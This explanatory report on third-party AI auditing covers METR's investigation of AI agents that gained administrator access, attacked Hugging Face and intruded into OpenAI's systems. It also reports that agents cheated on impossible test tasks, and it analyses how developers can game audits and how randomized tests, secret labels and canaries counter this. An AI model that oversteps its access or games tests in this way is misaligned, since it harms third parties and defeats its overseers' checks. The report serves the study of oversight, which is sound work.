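METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions beforehand. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR had wanted to go further. The Decoder reported in the summer that METR was urging companies to find out how the motives behind such behaviour arise from training and deployment, but the agreement left that out. It also didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

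OpenAI set the dates in scope, from June 26 to July 13. It told METR that on June 26 a model first gained administrator access to the software that the agents used as a message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. Those dates make sense for a study of the attack, but according to OpenAI's own technical report, agents left each other notes from May 12 onwards, and the agents behind the July message board were trained during that earlier period. Both the dates and the questions therefore excluded the most obvious place to look for the origin of the behaviour, as well as the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems.

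The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. There is a good security case for that, but it meant the investigators had to work from records and could not rerun an agent with one condition changed to see the effect.

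The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that powered the remaining 5 per cent or so of the agents. METR found that the model's reports often reflected the point of view of the agent they described, and could not rule out that they had misled the investigators. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The investigators also needed OpenAI to lift filters that interfered with their analysis and to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word).

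OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a broad description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. At the top of the public report, METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. This tells readers whether a deletion mattered without revealing what was deleted, but they have to trust METR's judgement. METR worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and acknowledges that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its substantive claims and praises OpenAI for sharing so much so early.

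OpenAI describes the exercise as a third-party assessment that informed its own analysis, and says it also used outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It stresses that the tested models lacked its products' safeguards, which it claims would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR did not assess that claim because safeguards were out of scope, though it thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it.

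In answer to the question that OpenAI added, METR concludes that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. The instructions warned that any other route to the answer would count as a failure, but OpenAI's version of the test never checked the route, so an agent could have passed by cheating. A developer or auditor that reports a score on a well-known test therefore needs to publish the grading rule it used as well as the test's name.

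### How much access an auditor needs

The Hugging Face investigators had a great deal of data and computing power but no access to the main model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one of these can make up for another. (Cen also co-wrote *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the defence of black-box access.) They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to play the auditor. Then they varied three things:

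- the probe's access, from the system's answers alone to its internal activity, one layer at a time
- its data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- its computing power, meaning the size of the probe

They ran every combination on three audit tasks. On two of them, they measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

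| Task | Systems tested | Effect of more access | Effect of more data or a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by up to 0.10 with either |
| Detecting answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Data helps up to about 100 queries per model, and probe size rarely helps |
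| Detecting lies by a language model | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first visible layer adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Data adds 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it |

Of the three, the swapped answers are the closest to gaming. When the auditor asks about one input, the developer returns the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite verdict with about the same confidence. An auditor who sees only the verdicts does no better than chance, however many queries they make. Access to the model's raw score adds 0.08 to the AUROC, and access to the layer nearest the output adds another 0.06. The middle layer adds almost nothing. The layer nearest the input adds 0.05, plausibly because it retains information about the input that later layers have lost.

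Goyal and colleagues conclude that access is decisive for detecting manipulation. Their result supports this, but it comes from tiny classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers. The design also nearly guaranteed that detection from answers alone would fail, since a yes or no looks the same whichever input produced it. A real black-box auditor has other options, such as planting questions whose true answers it already knows. Even with every layer visible, the average probe ranks about three in ten pairs in the wrong order.

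The developer in this experiment also passes on the model's real internal activity, but for the wrong input. A developer that controls the computer could invent the activity or run a different model. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking consistent activity across many layers is harder than flipping an answer, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

The lie-detection results are more relevant to chatbots, and they show how an auditor might trade off transcripts against internal access. On average, a probe with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scores 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scores 0.98. However, the tradeoff varies by model. Probes that use only the text of the replies score 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule that sets the right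 level of access for one could be wrong for the other.

These probes were trained on models that had been told to lie. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and it was close to chance on one kind. An auditor looking for a new kind of lie would face this weaker performance. The study's contour charts also somewhat overstate the probes' performance because they show the best of 64 runs, chosen by test-set score. The same bias helps a developer with many leaderboard entries.

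Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify the combination of access, data and computing power for each purpose, instead of access alone. This would let developers and auditors trade one for another. In a fairness audit, a developer that won't reveal its model's internal activity could offer more queries instead, without making the result much worse. Their experiment suggests that an auditor should refuse this trade when trying to detect swapped answers.

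### Who pays, and who may publish

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares AI assessment with accounting before the collapse of the energy company Enron. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie see the same danger in small AI assessors that depend on developers' fees. They add that an assessor's staff may hold shares in a developer or hope to work there later.

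Refusing fees removes only part of the problem. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship". It also shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies anyway. That is true of most technical fields, and disclosure is a reasonable response to friendships, but it is a weaker response when the auditor depends on access that the developer can end.

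In September 2026 Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. They could observe training, speak to staff and examine how models are built, which would cover the questions that the Hugging Face investigation left out. The first is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

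Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Arthur Andersen had the same kind of conflict when it audited Enron while also selling it consulting services. NPR noted that Accenture and Anthropic did not address this conflict in their press releases.

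The parties also disagree about what evaluators may publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of those people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

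Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

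Developers have good reasons for confidentiality. Evaluators who work inside one company could carry its methods to a rival, and Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary API access can let outsiders extract training data or copy a model's abilities. Companies and evaluators have discussed barring embedded staff from working at two developers at once, and having company employees watch them work. The first measure does little harm to the audit, at least if there are enough evaluators. The second is worse, because the employees also learn what the auditor is looking for.

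One of Reuters' sources adds that the information a developer most wants to protect can be what readers need to judge a risk. This is a reason to redact particular facts and let the evaluator say whether they mattered, as METR did. It doesn't justify letting the developer approve the whole report, since the developer could then also suppress a conclusion that contains no secret.

Auditors also learn from employees. METR's investigators, for example, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI later fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak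 to third parties. Such fear would hinder even an auditor with a strong contract.

### What laws and voluntary agreements require

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only laws requiring outside evaluations and specifying their extent would change this. Some governments already require audits for narrower purposes, as New York City does for bias in automated hiring tools. The rules for advanced general-purpose models leave much more to the developer.

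California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of such models to report "critical safety incidents". The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, according to Goyal and colleagues. OpenAI could therefore decide whether to have an outside investigation and on what terms.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026, would create licensed Independent Verification Organizations to check the work of frontier developers. It was still a proposal when Goyal and colleagues wrote in late November. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues for the bill by analogy with Boeing, which doesn't get to decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, in a place "where it can be seen and questioned"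 (Nolan, 2026). Licensing would stop a developer from hiring an unqualified auditor, but the developer could still choose the most lenient of the qualified ones unless somebody else made the assignment.

Developers of general-purpose AI can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice. A company that signs takes on the code's conditions, and one that doesn't must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie write that the code sets out situations in which developers must have independent assessments. Because signing is voluntary, this is consistent with NPR's report that the Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them.

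The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is entirely voluntary. It was made by executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and their pledges include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. CNBC reported in October that nobody had yet settled how to fund these auditors, how much access they would get or who they would report to. Those terms determine how easily a developer can influence the result.

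The US government also reviews models itself, under test conditions it keeps secret from the public. In August 2026 the administration told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews, according to Semafor. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests models, to pause its public reports. Secrecy can make a test harder to game if it keeps the developer from preparing. But officials had briefed some companies on the framework, while others complained that they knew too little about it to take part. This arrangement withholds information from the public and smaller developers, but does much less to keep the largest developers from preparing.

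## Choosing the test at random when the developer knows the odds

An auditor can publish every test it might run, along with the probability of each, and still make the audit hard to prepare for, as long as it then picks the actual test at random. A developer that knows the odds but not the outcome has to prepare for every test on the list or risk facing one it hasn't prepared for.

This idea is much older than AI auditing. The mathematicians Dresher and Kuhn first studied it for arms-reduction treaties, according to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013). They considered a country that wants to break a treaty in secret and an inspector who can make only a few visits.

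### The inspection game

The simplest version concerns train tickets. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a Munich passenger who either pays the fare $f$ or rides without a ticket, and a transport company that either checks the passenger, at a cost, or doesn't. A passenger without a ticket who meets an inspector pays a fine $b$, which is larger than the fare. If the company checked everyone, everyone would pay and the checks would bring in nothing. If it then stopped checking, people would stop paying. No fixed choice is stable, so both sides randomise. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the company checks each passenger with probability

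$$p^* = \frac{f}{b}$$

If a transport company charges a €3 fare and a €60 fine for riding without a ticket, it needs to check one passenger in 20. At that rate, the average fine per ticketless ride equals the fare, so dodging the fare saves nothing on average.

Avenhaus reports that Munich's real figures roughly fit this formula. But the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors earned back only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests one likely reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. Random checks are much less effective when people can anticipate them.

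The same reasoning shows how likely detection must be for an audit to deter gaming. Suppose a developer gains $G$ from gaming that the auditor misses and loses $L$ if the auditor detects it. If the chance of detection is $d$, gaming doesn't pay when

$$d > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the loss from being caught is 19 times the gain from gaming the test, a developer breaks even at a 5 per cent chance of detection. If a developer that fails can take the test again, the loss is close to zero and detection has to be almost certain, so choosing the test at random can't make up for a missing penalty.

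In the ticket game, some passengers still dodge the fare in equilibrium. An inspector can do better by announcing the odds of inspection in advance and being bound by them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. The inspected party then knows that it won't gain from cheating on average, and that the inspector can't inspect less often once everyone complies.

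### Ten configurations and three draws

Suppose the auditor of the invented chatbot has ten test configurations. Each makes dangerous requests in a different way, such as in Welsh, over twenty messages or through a coding tool. The developer has prepared the chatbot for six of them, and it would fail the other four. This example assumes that all ten test the same property, the refusal of dangerous requests, and that they are equally difficult, though real configurations often differ in difficulty.

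If the auditor always uses the same three configurations, the developer prepares for those and passes. If the auditor draws three at random without replacement, the chance that the developer has prepared for all of them is

$$\frac{\binom{6}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{20}{120} = \frac{1}{6}$$

The auditor therefore catches the developer five times in six. Under the condition above, gaming would be worthwhile only if the gain were more than five times the loss. The table shows how the chance of passing changes with the number of draws and the amount of preparation.

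| Configurations drawn | Passes if prepared for 6 of 10 | Passes if prepared for 8 of 10 | Passes if prepared for 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 33% | 62% | 80% |
| 3 | 17% | 47% | 70% |
| 4 | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| 5 | 2% | 22% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 13% | 40% |

A few random draws are enough to expose a developer that has prepared narrowly, but they often miss a single gap. A developer that has prepared for nine of ten configurations still passes 70 per cent of the time with three draws, so random draws can't replace worst-case testing.

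Equal odds make sense only if all the configurations take the same effort to prepare for. Suppose five of the ten take one unit of effort each, the other five take three units each, and the developer has eight units. It will prepare for the five easy ones and one hard one. If the auditor draws a single configuration with equal odds, the developer is ready for it 60 per cent of the time. The auditor can instead set the odds in proportion to the effort required, giving each easy configuration a 5 per cent chance and each hard one 15 per cent. The developer is then ready at most 40 per cent of the time, however it divides its eight units, because each unit adds at most 5 percentage points.

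The auditor should also test more often where the developer gains more from gaming. Avenhaus notes that arms inspectors have to put more effort into the areas where violators gain the most, and that violations concentrate there too. If a developer loses ten units when caught, deterring it from gaming a configuration where it would gain one unit takes at least a one-in-eleven chance of selection, and deterring it where it would gain five takes at least a one-in-three chance. Configurations where a missed failure would do the public the most harm also deserve extra weight.

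Every configuration should have some chance of being selected, or the developer can safely ignore it. An auditor that uses unequal odds must correct for them when it estimates an overall failure rate. Otherwise the configurations it draws most often will count too heavily in the estimate.

### Random questions against flexible models

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that, for very flexible models, choosing each question based on the previous answers is no better than sampling questions at random.

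In one version of the problem, a model gives a yes or no for each person, such as a prediction of whether that person will reoffend. The auditor measures demographic parity by comparing the rates of "yes" in two groups. The developer answers honestly during the audit but may switch to another model afterwards. The new model only has to give the same answers to the questions the auditor has already asked, since the auditor could ask those again.

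What matters is how far the gap between the groups could move after such a switch. Godinot and colleagues call the largest possible movement the diameter. If the developer's type of model can produce any pattern of answers at all, then

$$\text{diameter} = 2 - \big[P(X \in S \mid A) + P(X \in S \mid \text{not } A)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the audit set, and the two probabilities are the shares of group $A$ and of everyone else that the auditor has asked about. The gap can range from −1 to 1, so a diameter of 2 means the audit has ruled out no possible value of the gap. If the auditor has asked about 10 per cent of each group, the diameter is 1.8.

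The formula depends only on the number of questions about each group, so a random draw with the right number from each group does as well as the best strategy. This is because, when any pattern is possible, knowing the answer about one person doesn't help predict the answer about the next.

The theorem requires a finite set of possible inputs and a model type that can fit every pattern. It also applies when the auditor doesn't know the developer's model type, because the auditor then can't rule out any pattern. If the auditor knows the model is simple, each answer limits what the others can be, so well-chosen questions can work better than random ones.

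Godinot and colleagues extend the claim to models that can fit any answers on a limited number of inputs while closely following a chosen pattern on the rest. For these models they prove only a lower bound on the diameter, which doesn't rule out a strategy that does somewhat better than random sampling.

Godinot and colleagues ran experiments on three data sets, covering students' exam results, reoffending and income. They tried 500 settings of four kinds of model, from linear models to boosted decision trees, and audited a random 10 per cent of each data set. The diameter was larger for models that could fit random labels more easily, and it came close to 2 for the most flexible models on two of the data sets. The researchers conclude that no method can audit the large models now in production more efficiently than random sampling. That is plausible, but they tested no language models and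 measured only demographic parity.

Random sampling does at least as well as any other method here. It gives a good estimate for the model that answered the questions, but a diameter of 1.8 means that it places almost no limit on what the developer could run afterwards.

### When the developer knows more tests than the auditor

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an auditor whose list of tests is incomplete, unlike the lists considered so far.

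In Truong and colleagues' model, society cares about a set of tasks, each with a weight $\mu$ for how often it matters in practice. The auditor and the developer each know some of these tasks, and the developer may know more than the auditor. The auditor announces how it will choose and score the tasks, and the developer then builds whichever AI model it expects to score best. If the auditor publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list that omits tasks can guarantee the best result for society, because the omitted tasks may be the ones that matter most.

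They propose that the auditor keep its pool of tasks private and score the developer on one task drawn from it at random. The developer's best response is to do well on average across the tasks it thinks might come up. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the weights it gives them. The main theorem bounds how far the developer's model $\theta^M$ falls short of the best possible model:

$$\max_\theta u(\theta) - u(\theta^M) \le 4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

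In this formula, $u$ is average performance weighted by $\mu$, and $B$ is the largest difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV is the total variation distance, the share of weight that would have to move to turn one set of weights into the other. If the developer's expectations match what matters to society, the shortfall is zero. But the shortfall can never exceed $B$ anyway, so the bound is uninformative once the developer misplaces a quarter of the weight. (A tighter version of the same proof would move that point to half.)

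The bound doesn't include the auditor's knowledge, so an auditor who knows little can still motivate a well-informed developer. Suppose the auditor has never thought of testing in Welsh, but the developer knows that its chatbot is less safe in Welsh. The developer can ignore the problem if the auditor publishes an English-only list, but if the pool is private, it can't rule out a Welsh test and so has some reason to fix the problem. Truong and colleagues prove that the random test gives the developer reason to work on strictly more tasks than any published list does, provided the developer knows every task the auditor knows and thinks the auditor might use at least one task that the auditor doesn't in fact know.

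The second condition is the weak point because the benefit depends on the developer overestimating the auditor. A developer that has read five of the auditor's past reports and seen no Welsh in them may stop worrying about being tested on it. Tasks that neither side has thought of get no attention under either design.

Repeating the audit makes this worse. A single random task gives a very noisy score, and drawing $k$ tasks reduces the noise but shows the developer $k$ tasks each round. After $t$ rounds, Truong and colleagues bound the shortfall by $4B \cdot kt/(kt+|F|)$, where $|F|$ is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks, this bound guarantees nothing after the auditor has revealed about 133. They propose that the auditor keep finding gaps in its pool, for instance through users' complaints, and shift the draw towards them. The shortfall then shrinks over time to a level that depends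 on how well the auditor corrects the gaps.

To test this, researchers took the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and extracted eight underlying skills. They then simulated a developer with a fixed budget to divide among the skills and an auditor that knew 90 of 400 tasks, covering four skills. With random tests, a developer that knew all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. With published tests, the result stayed well below that, however many tasks the auditor published. Over 200 rounds of random tests, the shortfall grew steadily if the auditor never corrected its pool of tasks, but rose and then fell if it did.

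The simulation uses real data for the skills, but its developer behaves as the theory assumes, so it illustrates the theorems without testing whether companies respond this way. Correction may also be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues mention that HELM, a well-known collection of tests for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

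### Choosing when to test

Developers keep changing their systems after release, so auditors also have to choose when to test. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate this as a game of 12 rounds. The rounds stand for six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms.

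In each round, the developer reports a fairness score from 0 to 1 and the size of the sample used to calculate it. The auditor checks some of the rounds, learns the true score in each, and flags the report if it differs from the true score by more than sampling error could explain. For a score of 0.5, the allowed difference is about 0.03 with a sample of 1,000 and about 0.10 with a sample of 100.

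The simulated developer can game its reports in four ways:

- Delay: it reports the score from two rounds earlier.
- Drift: it adds 0.05 to every score.
- Cherry-picking: it makes five noisy estimates and reports the highest.
- Attrition: when the true score is below 0.40, it cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 and adds 0.05.

In a fifth strategy, the developer exploits the audit schedule by reporting honestly in the rounds that the auditor will check and adding 0.05 in all the others. For three of these strategies, the table gives the average round in which each audit policy first caught the strategy, counting the opening round as 0.

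| Audit policy | Drift | Attrition | Drift in unchecked rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, in round 5 | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| A check every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four rounds chosen at random, known to the developer | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| A check every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never |
| A check every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious result | 4.0 | Never | Never |

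Checking every third round caught cherry-picking after an average of 2.7 rounds and delay after an average of 6.4 rounds. The random schedule caught drift slightly sooner than the regular one, but only because the first of its four randomly chosen rounds tends to come early.

Policies without a minimum sample size all failed to detect attrition, because the smaller sample widened the auditor's margin of error enough to hide the false 0.05. Checking every round would not have helped. An auditor that randomises the timing of its checks therefore also has to control the sample size. However, a minimum would also flag a small service that honestly has fewer than 500 cases to report.

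In the runs behind the last column, the developer knew the actual rounds as well as the odds, so the results don't show that random audits fail when the draw is secret. Burnat and Davidson expect the fifth strategy to lose its guarantee if the auditor publishes the odds but keeps the draw private, though they did not run that version. If the auditor secretly draws four of 12 rounds, a developer that inflates its score in eight rounds has a 1 in 495 chance of escaping, because the auditor would have to draw exactly the other four. A developer that cheats in only one round still has a two in three chance of escaping.

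Even with a private draw, the developer may learn something from each visit. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a party that can count the inspector's visits and so knows when none are left. Suppose an auditor has one visit in four quarters, and the developer would lose as much from detection as it would gain from one successful violation. If the visit is equally likely in each quarter, the developer can behave until the visit and cheat afterwards, which works 75 per cent of the time. In von Stengel's solution, the auditor visits in each of the first three quarters with probability 20 per cent and in the last with probability 40 per cent. Waiting then works only 60 per cent of the time, and cheating straight away is no more profitable on average. Equal odds are best for the auditor only if detection ends the game with no further penalty.

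Von Stengel also shows that an inspector who commits to the randomised schedule can deter cheating for as long as inspections remain. The developer is no longer deterred after the last one. An auditor with a flexible budget can avoid this by making a separate random draw every quarter, so that one visit never makes the next less likely.

### Fairness and reproducibility

A developer could object that a random test is unfair because its result depends partly on luck. Critics could add that nobody can reproduce a test that depends on chance.

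The auditor can address much of this by publishing the odds beforehand and recording the draw. Every developer then faces the same odds, and anyone with access to the system and the test materials can later repeat the test with the same configurations. If neither side could steer the draw, the record also protects the developer from an auditor that picks the hardest tests and calls them random. The auditor has to keep the result of the draw hidden until the test begins.

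Publishing the odds doesn't necessarily weaken the test. The one-in-six chance in the ten-configuration example assumes that the developer knows them. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) also assume that the inspector tells the other side its procedures in advance. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, the other side complies.

Publishing the odds does have a drawback if the auditor's list has gaps, because the developer learns which tests will never come up. This removes the uncertainty that, in Truong and colleagues' model, gave the developer a reason to fix its chatbot's Welsh. An auditor could keep some of this uncertainty by publishing odds for the listed configurations and reserving a stated share of draws, perhaps one in ten, for unlisted ones. This would bring back some of the conflict between secrecy and public accountability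 that Truong and colleagues acknowledge.

A developer can still fairly complain of bad luck. With three draws, a developer whose chatbot fails in one configuration out of ten will fail the audit 30 per cent of the time, while a rival with an identical chatbot may pass. As with individual requests, the auditor can avoid this disparity by testing both chatbots on the same configurations. If a single failure carries a heavy penalty, the auditor should also report which configurations it drew and how the chatbot did in each, so that readers can tell a single gap from general neglect.

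## Keeping the test items hidden from the developer

Drawing test items at random protects an audit only while the developer can't see which items were drawn, and in most audits the questions go straight to the developer's own servers. The auditor then has to keep something else secret, such as information about the right answers or which answers count towards the result. With special hardware, the auditor can also hide the questions themselves.

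### Secret knowledge of the right answers

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that alters its answers to an audit while its customers keep getting the real ones. The developer receives all the questions at once, and the auditor again compares how often two groups, for example of loan applicants, get a "yes". To catch altered answers, the auditor relies on prior knowledge, meaning some idea of the answers an honest developer's system would give.

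This knowledge is useless if it is public. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that treat the two groups equally, and let $\mathcal{H}_a$ be the set of models that the auditor would find believable. A developer passes if its answers fit a model in both sets. If it knows $\mathcal{H}_a$, it can pick any model

$$h_m \in \mathcal{H}_a \cap \mathcal{F}$$

and send the auditor that model's answers. The proof needs the two sets to overlap, but if they didn't, no believable model would be fair and the auditor could fail the developer without asking anything. A developer can therefore fool any auditor who checks loan decisions only against a public data set, because the developer can consult the same data.

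Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor collect its own labelled examples, keep the labels secret, and flag the developer if more than a set share, $\tau$, of its answers are wrong. A developer that doesn't know the labels does best to change as few of its real answers as possible. It can do this with standard methods for making a model fairer, applied to the audit's questions instead of to the product. Each correct answer it changes adds an error, and enough of these errors put it over the limit.

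How much this helps depends on how many extra errors the limit allows. Suppose the auditor asks about 200 people in each of two groups and allows 20 per cent errors, or 80 in all. If the developer's honest answers contain 60 errors, it can make 20 correct answers wrong and stay within the limit. If all 20 are in the same group, it can narrow the gap between the groups by ten percentage points.

Researchers trained models to predict employment from US census data and to recognise features of celebrities' faces, then simulated a developer using four methods to disguise the models' unfairness. The developer could hide differences of 10 to 20 points. As the auditor's sample grew from 100 to 5,000 questions, the hidden difference shrank to zero in only one of the four settings shown, where the model had to tell whether a celebrity was smiling. Competent models all do well at that task, so the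 auditor could set a strict limit. In the other three settings, the developer could still hide some unfairness at every sample size tested.

Even these results may overstate how well the method works. The researchers set the limit at the error rate of the best model they had trained, so an honest developer with a slightly worse model would exceed it and appear to be cheating. A real auditor would have to allow more errors, which would also make actual cheating harder to detect.

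Secret labels also fail completely when a system that matched them exactly would pass the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove this for fairness audits. If the labels already treat groups equally, faking equal treatment never moves the system's answers further from them. Tests of refusals have the same problem. The developer knows that the right answer to every dangerous request is to refuse, and each faked refusal makes the system's answers look more correct. In such a test, the auditor needs to know how the system really answers, and can use canaries, which are test items for which the auditor already has the system's true answers.

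### An audit in which the developer answers everything

In August 2026 Godinot and colleagues published R²esPIR, a four-step audit protocol that lets the developer see all the possible questions but not which ones the auditor uses.

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a large candidate set. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The developer runs its system on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It then sends the auditor a commitment, a short digest that fixes the contents of the table without revealing them.
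3. The auditor draws the audit set at random from the candidates and fetches only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.
4. The auditor checks that the answers came from the committed table, measures the gap between the groups, and passes the developer if the gap is within the tolerance.

Private information retrieval lets someone read an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which one. Suppose the auditor wants an answer from column 7 of the developer's table. The auditor writes a list with one number for each column, a 1 for column 7 and a 0 for all the others, and encrypts each number separately. Encrypted ones and zeros look alike, so the developer can't tell which column the auditor wants. But the developer can still do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, so it multiplies each column by its encrypted number and adds up the results.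 Every column except the seventh is multiplied by 0, so when the auditor decrypts the sum, it gets the contents of column 7.

Retrieving the answers takes little time or traffic. With a 128 KiB table, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, one query took about a millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. With an 8 GiB table, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. Running the developer's system probably takes more computation, since with 2,000 candidates and an audit set of 400 it answers five times as many questions as in an ordinary audit. The developer could avoid seeing the questions at all by running its model on encrypted inputs, but every layer of the model would then need encrypted arithmetic, which is much slower.

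Godinot and colleagues' claim that the auditor learns nothing beyond the answers in its audit set is doubtful, because the encrypted reply covers a whole column of the table. Ordinary private retrieval hides which entries the auditor chose, but it doesn't prevent the auditor from learning others. A developer that considers its answers a trade secret should ask for a stricter variant.

### How many answers a developer has to change

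In an ordinary audit, the developer sees the audit set and can alter the answers that matter. Let $d$ be the true gap between the two groups' rates of "yes", $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, and $n_{\min}$ the number of audit items about the smaller group. Changing one answer moves the gap by at most $1/n_{\min}$, so to pass, the developer must change at least

$$m = \big\lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \big\rceil$$

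answers. With 400 items, two equal groups and a gap 0.01 above the tolerance, that is $0.01 \times 200 = 2$.

To detect such changes, the auditor plants $k$ canaries in the audit set. If the developer changes $m$ of $n$ answers, and $q$ is the chance that it can't tell a canary from any other item, the probability that at least one canary comes back altered is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^{k}$$

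With two changes in 400, five canaries and $q = 0.8$, this is only 2 per cent.

Under R²esPIR, the developer has to alter answers in the candidate set without knowing which ones the auditor will read. Let $N_{\min}$ be the number of candidates about the smaller group. The main theorem states that the developer passes with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it changes

$$m = \left\lceil \left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min} \right\rceil$$

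answers in a way that narrows the gap as much as possible. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky draw. For 2,000 candidates in two equal groups, an audit set of 400 and a 95 per cent chance of passing, the margin is about 0.21 and the number of changes is 220. Five canaries would then expose the developer 37 per cent of the time instead of 2.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because 220 changes are enough to pass but not the minimum needed. Godinot and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on the effort of cheating, which is correct for the ordinary audit. For the hidden audit, the theorem doesn't show that a developer needs 220 changes. A refinement in the paper's appendix reduces the number to 198, and the usual bell-curve approximation reduces it much further. The table uses that approximation and assumes that each group gets "yes" about half the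 time.

| Audit | Answers changed | Share of answers changed | Chance that the gap passes | Chance that five canaries detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
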